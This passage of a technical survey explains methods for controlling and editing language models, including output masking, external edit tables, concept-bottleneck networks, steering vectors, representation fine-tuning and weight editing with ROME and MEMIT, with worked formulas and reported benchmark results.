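Reddy and colleagues use the same formula to explain how masking can do harm. Masking also raises the probability of wrong answers, some far more than others. Suppose a grammar allows only two answers, each two tokens long. The model gives the right answer's first token a probability of 50% and its second 90%, or 45% in all. The wrong answer's tokens get 30% and 10%, or 3% in all. The mask blocks all other first tokens, so the right answer's first token now has a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. Only one second token is then allowed, so the whole answer has the same probability.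 Masking has raised the right answer from 45% to 62.5%, as Nguyen and colleagues proved, but it has also raised the wrong one from 3% to 37.5%. Generating answers freely and discarding the invalid ones would give the right answer 94% of the time, though this is slow when valid outputs are rare.

The distortion is greatest when the model assigns little probability to the allowed tokens. A model that would otherwise begin with "Ok" may assign almost none to the opening bracket of a JSON object. Reddy and colleagues therefore let the model write a draft without the mask, then apply the mask to a second answer written with the draft in context. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 15.2% to 39.0%. But the draft also let the model work through the problem before answering, so reduced distortion may not account for the whole gain.

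In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems with no required format, with a prompt that asked for a format such as JSON or XML, and with the same prompt plus a mask. The prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Letting the models answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics problems when a mask enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

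Masks can also help when they contain information about the task. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names and allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Rules that exclude impossible answers, like this one, improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. Rules about the reasoning had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

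These results suggest that masking does little harm if the model can reason freely first and the mask applies only to the final answer. Masking may still be slow. In tests of small models on GSM8K, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a simple prompt, and that an optimised prompt produced more answers that were both correct and usable.

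### Edits kept outside the network

An operator can also correct a fact without changing the network, by storing the correction in a separate table or collection of documents. The most familiar method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the stored text closest to the user's question and adds it to the prompt. Changing a record is a symbolic edit, but the record reaches the model as words, which the model may ignore. *CRANE* (2026) reports that when researchers put an edited fact into the context of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, the edit succeeded only 21.8% of the time, compared with 97–100% for another model, LLaVA.

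*HoReN* (2026) describes two other methods, which store activations or weights. GRACE keeps a table of activations, each paired with the activation that should replace it at one chosen layer. WISE writes its edits into a copy of one MLP block and leaves the original unchanged. Both are partly neuronal because the stored numbers don't represent named concepts, although a rule determines when the network uses them.

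All these methods have to decide whether a stored edit applies to a new question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) proposes an editor that searches for a candidate entry, then runs a second check to decide whether to use it. If the test for a match is too strict, the edit fails to generalise. *CRANE* found that GRACE recognised only exact repeats of a query, so the model gave the old answer when shown a different photograph of the same subject. A test that is too loose applies the edit to unrelated questions.

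*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) introduces INLAY, an editor built to study this decision. Its design is close to purely symbolic. The model's weights stay frozen, and each edit is a row in a table. The row contains the tokens of the new answer and a numerical summary of the question, produced by a separate text encoder. When a user asks something, INLAY looks for the most similar row. A gate then checks that the similarity is high enough, that no other row is nearly as close, and that the question concerns the same relation as the edit, such as "chief executive of", and not just the same subject.

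If the gate opens, INLAY adds a bias at each step to the logit of the stored answer's next token, large enough to make that logit the highest. The bias changes only that token's logit. Adding a vector to the residual stream would change many logits at once, because the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits has a direction for each token, and these directions overlap. If the gate stays closed, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the unedited model's. Adding a row to the table takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting the row removes the edit completely. But anyone with access to the table can insert a false answer just as quickly.

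Singh used INLAY to test whether current benchmarks can measure the decision to apply an edit. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, the system tried every available action: reciting the stored answer, reasoning over retrieved evidence, and ignoring the edits. Singh then compared two policies. One chose the best action for each question in hindsight. The other was a single line of code that recited the stored answer where it could and otherwise reasoned over the evidence. Both answered 78.74% of the questions correctly. Ignoring the edits gave the right answer to only 19 questions, and another action also gave the right answer to each of those.

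The reason is that these datasets expect the edited answer, which is usually false in the real world, so a model that answers from its own knowledge is almost always wrong. A gate that always used the edits would get a perfect score for its decisions. To check this explanation, Singh deleted the relevant edit for about half of the questions, which made ignoring the table the right choice for them. A perfect gate then beat the one-line policy by 4.2 percentage points, and ignoring the edits was the only correct action for 52 questions.

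Singh's conclusion that benchmarks "cannot measure this decision at all" is too broad. It holds for the main questions in these datasets, but CounterFact also scores whether an edit leaves neighbouring facts alone, and in Singh's own results INLAY got about 82% on this. Another benchmark, RippleEdits, tests other facts about the same subject. With GPT-J-6B, INLAY preserved only 5% of these, while the unedited model answered 17% correctly. In a separate test, the gate opened wrongly 97% of the time, and checking the relation reduced this only to 67%.

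INLAY also can't help the model reason from the facts it supplies, because it applies the bias after the last layer. On the full RippleEdits benchmark, which also tests whether a model's answers reflect the consequences of an edit, retrieval-augmented generation scored 39.6% with GPT-J-6B and INLAY scored 22.5%. A program can partly make up for this by splitting a question into steps and looking up each one. Singh's first version answered only 5% of questions correctly, because it stopped whenever a step had no entry in the table. Having the model answer those steps without the table raised the score to 47.5%, compared with 22.5% for asking the whole question at once.

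### Networks with named units

A third approach is to build a network whose internal units have names from the start. In a concept-bottleneck model, the network first scores a list of human-chosen concepts, and a simple final layer computes the output from those scores. An operator can change a score and see how the output changes. This edits an activation, but the operator picks it by name instead of searching the trained network for a direction.

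Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of named concepts to Llama3-8B. For a collection of news articles, the concepts were world, sport, business and technology. A few concepts cannot represent everything needed to write a sentence, so Sun and colleagues added a second layer of unnamed units beside the first. They trained the model both to predict the next token and to give the right concept the highest score.

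The unnamed units in this design can also carry information about the topic, and if the final layer relies on them, changing the "sport" unit does little. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess the concept from the unnamed units, and trained those units to make its guesses no better than chance. To steer the model, they set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0. The text then matched the chosen concept 76–95% of the time across four datasets, compared with 21–69% for models trained without the classifier.

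Information can also leak through the named units themselves. A "sport" unit might take slightly different values for football and tennis, and later layers could learn to use the difference. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. Correcting a unit can then make the model's answers worse, because the correction removes the extra information.

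Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger attempt, Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, which the model multiplies by a score between 0 and 1. The final state of the network is the sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. A single matrix turns h into logits, so each concept's contribution to each token's logit is known exactly.

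Guide Labs trained the model on text that another model had labelled with concepts. To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels during training, especially early on. It also randomly dropped ε so that the model would rely on it less. Removing ε altogether would have forced everything through the concepts, but Guide Labs kept ε because the model was noticeably less capable without it. In the finished model, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the logits. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that an operator can control by name is smaller.

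Steering is not simple even with an exact formula for the logits. Subtracting the vector for a concept about publishing lowered the scores of words such as "Publisher" but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem", whose directions pointed the opposite way. Guide Labs solved this by subtracting only the positive contributions. To promote a concept, it adds the concept's vector at several layers, like an ordinary steering vector. At first this failed for many of the rarer concepts, and roughly a third of those tested never became active at any strength. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence with the text's quality, steering scored 1.02, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Further training, partly with added vectors, raised the steering score to 1.15.

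Guide Labs' announcement of *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents concept control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. An outside test was much less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether it noticed those in danger. Among the cases written by a physician, it caught 47 dangerous ones and missed 85. The researchers then changed the scores of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of danger. In the best of their main settings, which switched these concepts off, the model caught 17 of the cases it had missed but missed 25 it had caught before. Switching off random concepts gained 26 and lost 29, so choosing the associated concepts rather than random ones made no detectable difference. Basu and colleagues describe the concept library as medical, but Guide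 Labs built it from general text, so it may have lacked the concepts this task needed.

### What can be written as a rule

Symbolic control is exact when a program can tell from the tokens or records alone whether a rule applies and whether the output satisfies it. For example, a program can check that brackets match, that an answer has four letters or that a row no longer exists. In these cases the operator knows before the model runs that the output will satisfy the rule, however the model represents its inputs internally. But the program enforces a mistaken rule just as strictly. If a grammar allows at most three digits, the model cannot answer 1,024 even when that is correct.

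Most of what people want from a model is harder to write down as a rule. A rule that replaces "350°F" with "450°F" misses "177°C" and "three hundred and fifty degrees", and it also changes the temperature in a recipe for roast chicken. The operator can add more patterns, but the rule should apply only when the sentence is about baking cakes, and that depends on the sentence's meaning. Designers therefore leave this judgement to a learned component, such as INLAY's gate or the part of Steerling-8B that scores concepts. Once that component has decided, the rule still runs exactly as written, but the edit as a whole is only as reliable as the component's decision.

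## Representation editing: changing activations while the model runs

In representation editing, a small program attached to the model reads the residual stream h at a chosen layer and replaces it with an edited vector h′. The remaining layers then run on h′. Methods differ in how they compute h′ from h, but nearly all assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

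This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, became popular after 2013, when researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. Even then, how often this worked depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) cites a well-known set of word vectors that solved 75% of such analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

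Sentiment is one of the best-supported examples in language models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a single direction with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Removing this direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas accounted for nearly half of that loss, so the model was storing a summary of the sentiment at tokens that carry no sentiment themselves.

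The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, where a feature is any concept or relation in the input. This is false for at least some networks. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral when they add. The weak version is that at least some features are directions, which is hard to disprove because finding features that aren't directions doesn't contradict it.

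Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim about linear representation should name one model, one location in it, one feature, one set of inputs and a tolerated error. Such a claim has two parts, and either can fail without the other. The first is that a linear formula Wh + b recovers the feature from the activations h within that error. The second, which steering depends on, is that the model uses the representation, so that editing it changes the output as a real change in the concept would.

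The choice of feature can change the result. Linear probes trained on a model that plays the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at one layer rose to 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that two studies may be testing different ones.

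### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest edit adds a steering vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the second tracked sentiment. With h = (2, 1), v = (0, 1) and α = 3, the edit gives (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4). The later layers then receive an activation that normally occurs with much more positive text. A negative α pushes the activation towards negative sentiment.

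The usual way to find v is to subtract one average from another:

v = (mean of h on examples with the concept) − (mean of h on examples without it)

If activations average (2, 3) on positive reviews and (2, 1) on negative ones, the difference is (0, 2), which scaled to length 1 gives v = (0, 1). Subtracting cancels whatever the two groups share, such as being about films. Other differences between the groups remain, so if the positive reviews are also longer, v will point partly towards length.

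*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two standard ways to make and apply a steering vector. Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs of prompts and adds the average at every position as the model generates text. For example, an operator could steer the output language by pairing French sentences with their English translations.

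An operator can also remove a direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v, with v of length 1

The term h·v measures how far h extends along v. In the example it is 1, so the result is (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0). The vector v must have length 1, because with v = (0, 2) the formula would give (2, −3) and reverse the sentiment. Removal has no strength setting, and it erases differences between inputs along v, so both (2, 1) and (2, 4) become (2, 0). But zero is not always neutral. If neutral text averages 2 on the second coordinate, setting that coordinate to 0 makes the later layers process the text as negative.

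### Clamping a feature from a sparse autoencoder

To subtract averages, the operator has to choose a concept first and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate directions without labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(h) · d_i

Each d_i is one direction in the dictionary, and f_i(h) is its level for this input, which is zero for most directions most of the time. People, or another model, then name each direction after the texts in which its level is high. Clamping holds one level at a chosen value c:

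h′ = h + (c − f_i(h)) · d_i

Clamping the level at 4 adds 3d_i if the level is 1 and nothing if it is already 4. A steering vector would add the same amount in both cases.

The best-known example dates from May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of the model, available to the public for 24 hours, with this feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

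The demonstration shows that the feature affects the output, but it is weaker evidence of the feature's ordinary role. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the feature's name fits only at very high activation levels. A typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, according to Anthropic's own scoring. Anthropic held the feature at about ten times its usual maximum for the demonstration.

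Steering vectors taken from SAEs have not clearly outperformed those computed from differences between average activations. In one set of comparisons that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, a difference-of-means vector beat an SAE feature for 58.7% of concepts.

### Edits that depend on the input

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount. Representation fine-tuning, introduced in *ReFT* (2024), instead learns a shift that depends on h. Its main form, LoReFT, changes h only along r chosen directions, where r is small:

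h′ = h + U(Wᵀh + b − Uᵀh)

The columns of U are the r directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Uᵀh gives the current coordinates of h along these directions, and Wᵀh + b gives the new ones. The edit replaces the current coordinates with the new ones and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The operator finds U, W and b by gradient descent on examples of the desired output, with the model's own weights frozen.

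In two dimensions, take r = 1, U = (0, 1), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 2. For h = (2, 1), the new second coordinate is 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3, which gives (2, 3). For h = (4, 1), it is 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, which gives (4, 4). The simpler edits are special cases of this formula. Setting W equal to U adds b times the direction U to every activation, and setting W and b to zero removes each activation's component along U.

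This flexibility requires more numbers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a count of about 2rn for a residual stream of n dimensions, compared with n for a steering vector. With n = 4,096 and r = 4, that is 32,768 numbers instead of 4,096. A variant called DiReFT drops the −Uᵀh term and the right-angle requirement, so it adds to the old coordinates instead of replacing them.

Another way to make an edit depend on the input is to apply it only when a condition holds. *GAPS* (2026) writes the general form with a gate g(h), a number between 0 and 1 that scales the shift:

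h′ = h + g(h) · αv

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses a gate that is either 0 or 1. The operator extracts one vector for the behaviour and another for the condition. While the model reads the prompt, the program checks how well the activations align with the condition vector. If the alignment passes a threshold, the program adds the behaviour vector in every later pass, so the edit affects each token the model writes. A shop could use this to make its chatbot more cheerful, except when a customer writes about a death in the family. While the gate is closed, the model runs as it would without the edit. But the method is very sensitive to the threshold and other settings, and its gate, like INLAY's, can open at the wrong time.

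Newer gates act on smaller units. GAPS edits a coordinate of h only if its values differ clearly between examples with and without the concept, and its current value is closer to those in the unwanted examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gates each token separately, editing only those on the wrong side of a boundary along v. One version moves all of these tokens to the same target value. Another reflects each one across the boundary. If the boundary for positive sentiment is at 2, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1 and a token at −1 moves to 5.

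### Layer, token position and strength

Operators usually pick a layer near the middle of the network or try every layer. Lee and colleagues found that studies of sentiment, political perspective and several other traits mostly report the best results at middle layers. Theory does not explain why, because the proofs that training encourages linear structure apply only to the last layer.

Middle layers are a poor choice for some concepts. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to steer models that were about to answer "London" towards "Paris". In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the edit had no effect in the middle but worked at layer 22. To predict such results, Billa applied the matrix that produces the model's logits to the residual stream at earlier layers, and measured how often the right answer already had the highest logit. Across 24 pairs of categories,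 the highest rate at any layer correlated with how well steering worked (0.86 to 0.91 in five models). For continents, the rate reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For odd and even numbers, the rate was under 0.05, and steering had almost no effect.

A layer could contain the information even when its score was low. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered most answers in all five of Billa's main groups of questions, although the model's own final matrix recovered none. Steering with averages fails there because v does not point towards the right tokens. However, Billa's questions all had one-token answers, which favours layers close to the output. Sentiment spreads over many words, and an edit to it may need more layers to take effect.

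The operator also chooses which tokens to edit. Editing a prompt token changes the keys and values that later layers compute from it. Every later token can attend to those, so an edit at one position can affect a whole answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that a suitable shift of existing tokens can give an attention head the same output as adding words to the prompt would. The match is exact for one activation and weakens as the activation changes. Editing more positions does not necessarily prevent this, because each position can add a condition that the shift has to meet.

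The same steering strength α can have different effects at different layers, because activations differ in length from layer to layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, therefore multiplied α by a factor that makes strengths comparable across layers. For each behaviour, they then found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. This range differed considerably between models. According to the theory in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), increasing α eventually starts to lower the probabilities of unrelated tokens while still raising those of the target tokens. A strength in this range keeps the text on the target concept.

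### Why strong edits damage text

An edit that is too strong makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trace part of the problem to the way addition turns the activation towards v and changes its length at the same time.

In the example, h = (2, 1) has length √5, about 2.24, and makes an angle of 63° with v. Adding 3v gives (2, 4), which has length 4.47 and makes an angle of 27° with v, so the edit turns the vector by 37° and doubles its length. A vector ten times as long, (20, 10), starts at the same angle, but adding 3v gives (20, 13), which turns it by only 6° and lengthens it by 7%. The same α can therefore change one token's activation much more than another's.

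Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two changes with the formula

h′ = β · r · (γv + √(1 − γ²) · u)

where r is the length of h, v has length 1, and u is the direction of whatever part of h does not lie along v. The operator chooses γ, the cosine of the final angle with v, and β, which scales the length. Setting β = 1 keeps the original length, as recent "spherical" methods do, on the theory that a concept depends on direction alone.

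They tested this theory on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two datasets on sentiment, one on truthfulness and one on toxicity. Linear probes could identify each concept almost as well from activations scaled to a standard length as from the originals. Probes that received only the length did little better than guessing, which suggests that the information about these concepts is mostly in the direction of the activations.

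Length still affected the quality of the text, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to ordinary writing. At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting, increasing β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The measures of the target concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all values of β.

Their suggested explanation is that a strong turn at fixed length shrinks the other components of h. For example, turning (2, 1) to the direction of (2, 4) without changing its length gives (1, 2), which halves the first coordinate. If h starts with no component along v, raising the cosine to 0.7 at fixed length shrinks the rest of h to 71% of its original size. With β = 1.2, the rest shrinks only to 86%.

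One problem with this explanation is that most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block uses it, so the next layer receives the same input from (1, 2) as from (2, 4). Length can matter only through what later layers add, because the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. The experiments also covered only one layer in each model, three quarters of the way through, and four values of β. They support adjusting angle and length separately but do not give a rule for choosing the length in a new model.

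*Curveball Steering* (2026) examines another possible source of damage. A model's normal activations may lie on a curved surface, in which case pushing them in a straight line would move them off it. In tests on artificial data, the distance from the surface grew with the strength of the push, and a method that followed the curve did better where the curvature was high.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) examines how steering affects attention. The steering adds a vector λr to the queries, which changes the score between a query and the key k_j by λ(r·k_j)/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Attention shifts between tokens unless this change is the same for every token. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of a head's attention, and stronger steering more often drew attention away from them.

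Preventing every such shift in attention preserved the model's other abilities but removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues therefore removed only the parts of the vector that moved attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. This reduced the performance loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. The calculation does not apply directly to edits of the residual stream, which change keys, values and MLP outputs as well as queries.

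### The same vector on different inputs

An edit that works on average may fail on many individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure the effect of steering on each input, using 40 sets of two-option questions. On several sets, steering moved almost half of the answers away from the intended option. Part of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour being steered. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, although the researchers had balanced the labels in the examples used to build the vectors. The same sets tended to be hard to steer in both models tested, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B.

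Later work confirmed the problem and found warning signs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors built with several prompt styles. The vectors from every style raised the average preference for the intended answer, but they lowered it on 29–43% of inputs, depending on the style. In the six sets of questions most resistant to steering, this happened on about half of inputs. Changing the prompt style therefore does not solve the problem.

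Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows that an operator can often spot an unreliable vector before using it. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs of examples pointed the same way. If one pair differs by (1, 0.2) and another by (−1, 0.2), the average difference is (0, 0.2), but neither pair differs mainly in that direction. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along v. Braun concludes that unreliable vectors are straight-line approximations to behaviours that the model does not represent along a straight line. But the experiments used multiple-choice questions and Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for newer models writing freely.

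Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a different explanation, in which every concept is a direction but the directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of them must overlap. The ideal edit for each input moves the current activation to one that expresses the target concept in fluent text. A vector estimated from other examples has a part along this ideal direction and a part that points sideways. The sideways part mixes the target concept with others. If the target dominates the mixture, the edit takes effect easily, and if the others dominate, they weaken or delay it.

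Two vectors at the same angle to the ideal line can give different results if their sideways parts point in different directions. Gao and colleagues report evidence of this structure for 100 concepts in several models. They also prove that the operator can predict the size of the sideways part but not its effect on a particular input. The proof assumes that the operator does not know which concepts make up the difference between the two activations, so a reliable way to identify these concepts could improve the predictions.

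Conditional edits do not remove this variation. A gate that checks whether text is already positive can skip inputs that need no change, but the operator cannot use it to predict whether the vector will work on the others.

### Side effects on other behaviour

If directions overlap, pushing along one changes others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define this damage exactly. If f is the direction of some other feature, the edit changes the activation's alignment with it by f·(h′ − h). Collateral damage is the average of the squares of these changes:

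E[(f·(h′ − h))²] = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

In the two-dimensional example, h′ − h is (0, 3). A feature along (1, 0) does not change, while a feature along (0.6, 0.8) changes by 2.4, which adds 2.4² = 5.76 to the average. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on six tests of general ability was lower when this damage was greater, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

The definition also suggests a remedy. COAST, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the activation's length fixed and sets how closely it should align with v. In thousands of dimensions, many activations meet both requirements, so COAST searches for the one that does the least damage. Nobody can list every feature, so they estimate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. With this estimate, moving in directions that the model uses heavily counts as more damage. The method adds 0.9–4% computational overhead when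 the model runs.

Ong and colleagues measured side effects on behaviour directly. They wrote descriptions of 67 behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty, and built a difference-of-means vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. The researchers steered with each of these at five strengths, and another model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours.

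Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 pairs for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either fuller and more helpful or shorter and plainer. An operator who asks for one trait may therefore mostly be changing how much the model elaborates. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

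The angle between two steering vectors, which operators often use to check for side effects, predicted them poorly. The angle is the same whichever vector is used for steering, but the effects can be opposite. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Even the best of several such similarity measures explained no more than 23% of the variation.

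Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by accounting for the layers between the edit and the probe. They used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a shift at the edited layer affects a later layer, then applied a probe for the other behaviour at that later layer. For the larger side effects, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases, which is accurate enough to decide which side effects to test first.

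## Parameter editing: changing the stored weights

An operator can compute the change to the weights directly from the fact being edited, or find it by further training on examples. Most direct methods change the second matrix of an MLP, because researchers treat that matrix as a store of facts.

### MLP layers as key-value stores

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) rewrites the computation in an MLP as a sum over neurons (leaving out constant terms):

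MLP(x) = Σ_i f(x·k_i) · v_i

Here x is the MLP's input, f is its non-linear function, k_i is the row of the first matrix that feeds neuron i, and v_i is the column of the second matrix that the neuron's activation multiplies. If x is close in direction to k_i, neuron i becomes active and adds v_i to the output. The paper conjectured that each key k_i detects a pattern in the text and its value v_i represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.

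Editing methods use a slightly different version. They treat the whole list of neuron activations as one key k and the MLP's output as one value v, so the second matrix W maps k to v (Wk = v). For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", k is the list of activations at "Needle", and v contains information about the Space Needle, such as that it is in Seattle. To change the fact, the operator edits W so that it returns a different value for k. A matrix can return any chosen values for several keys if none of the keys is a linear combination of the others. But W receives far more keys than the MLP has neurons, so a change meant for one key usually affects others too.

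### ROME: one fact at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this view into an editing method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. They looked for a new matrix W′ that returns exactly v for the key k and otherwise changes as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V their values. The problem is then to

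minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

Meng and colleagues assumed that training had already made W the best fit to the old pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector with one entry per output, changes this condition to

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the old condition from the new one removes V. With C written for KKᵀ, what remains is (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, or

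W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into W′k = v gives

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The update is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector Λ and a row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Λ is the difference between the desired and current outputs, multiplied by a scalar.

Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k is (1, 0), Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix maps k to v. It still maps the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to k, to (0, 1), but it maps the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). In general, the edit changes the output for another key q by Λ times the overlap (C⁻¹k)·q, so side effects grow with the overlap.

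The matrix C shifts the side effects away from common keys. Suppose the squared components of the old keys along (0.6, 0.8) add up to ten times as much as those at right angles to it. The same edit then gives about (0.51, 0.89) for the key (0.6, 0.8), much closer to the original output, but the rarer key (0, 1) now gives (0.64, 0.36).

To get k, Meng and colleagues ran the model on the subject's name after several short random prefixes and averaged the MLP's activations at the name's last token. To get v, they used gradient descent to find an MLP output that made the model give the new answer. A penalty kept the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model would still describe the Space Needle as a tower. This step edits a representation without changing any weights, and the rank-one update then makes the edit permanent. They estimated C from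 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text. They edited layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, a choice guided by causal tracing, which is a test of which activations can restore a fact in a damaged run. An edit took about two seconds on one GPU.

They also built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that has since become a standard test. When ROME made one edit at a time to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ROME edited the model to describe Pierre Curie as a medical researcher, it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. After the same edit with MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits, the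 model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

Other side effects are harder to score. After ROME edited a model to say that Microsoft developed the game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris does not change the model's answer about which landmark stands in Seattle. The rank-one form of the weight change can also reveal an edit, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

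### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME's exact constraint is a problem when there are thousands of new facts, because meeting every one leaves little freedom to preserve the old ones. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore replaced it with a compromise. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the gaps between wanted and current outputs, the update is

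Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

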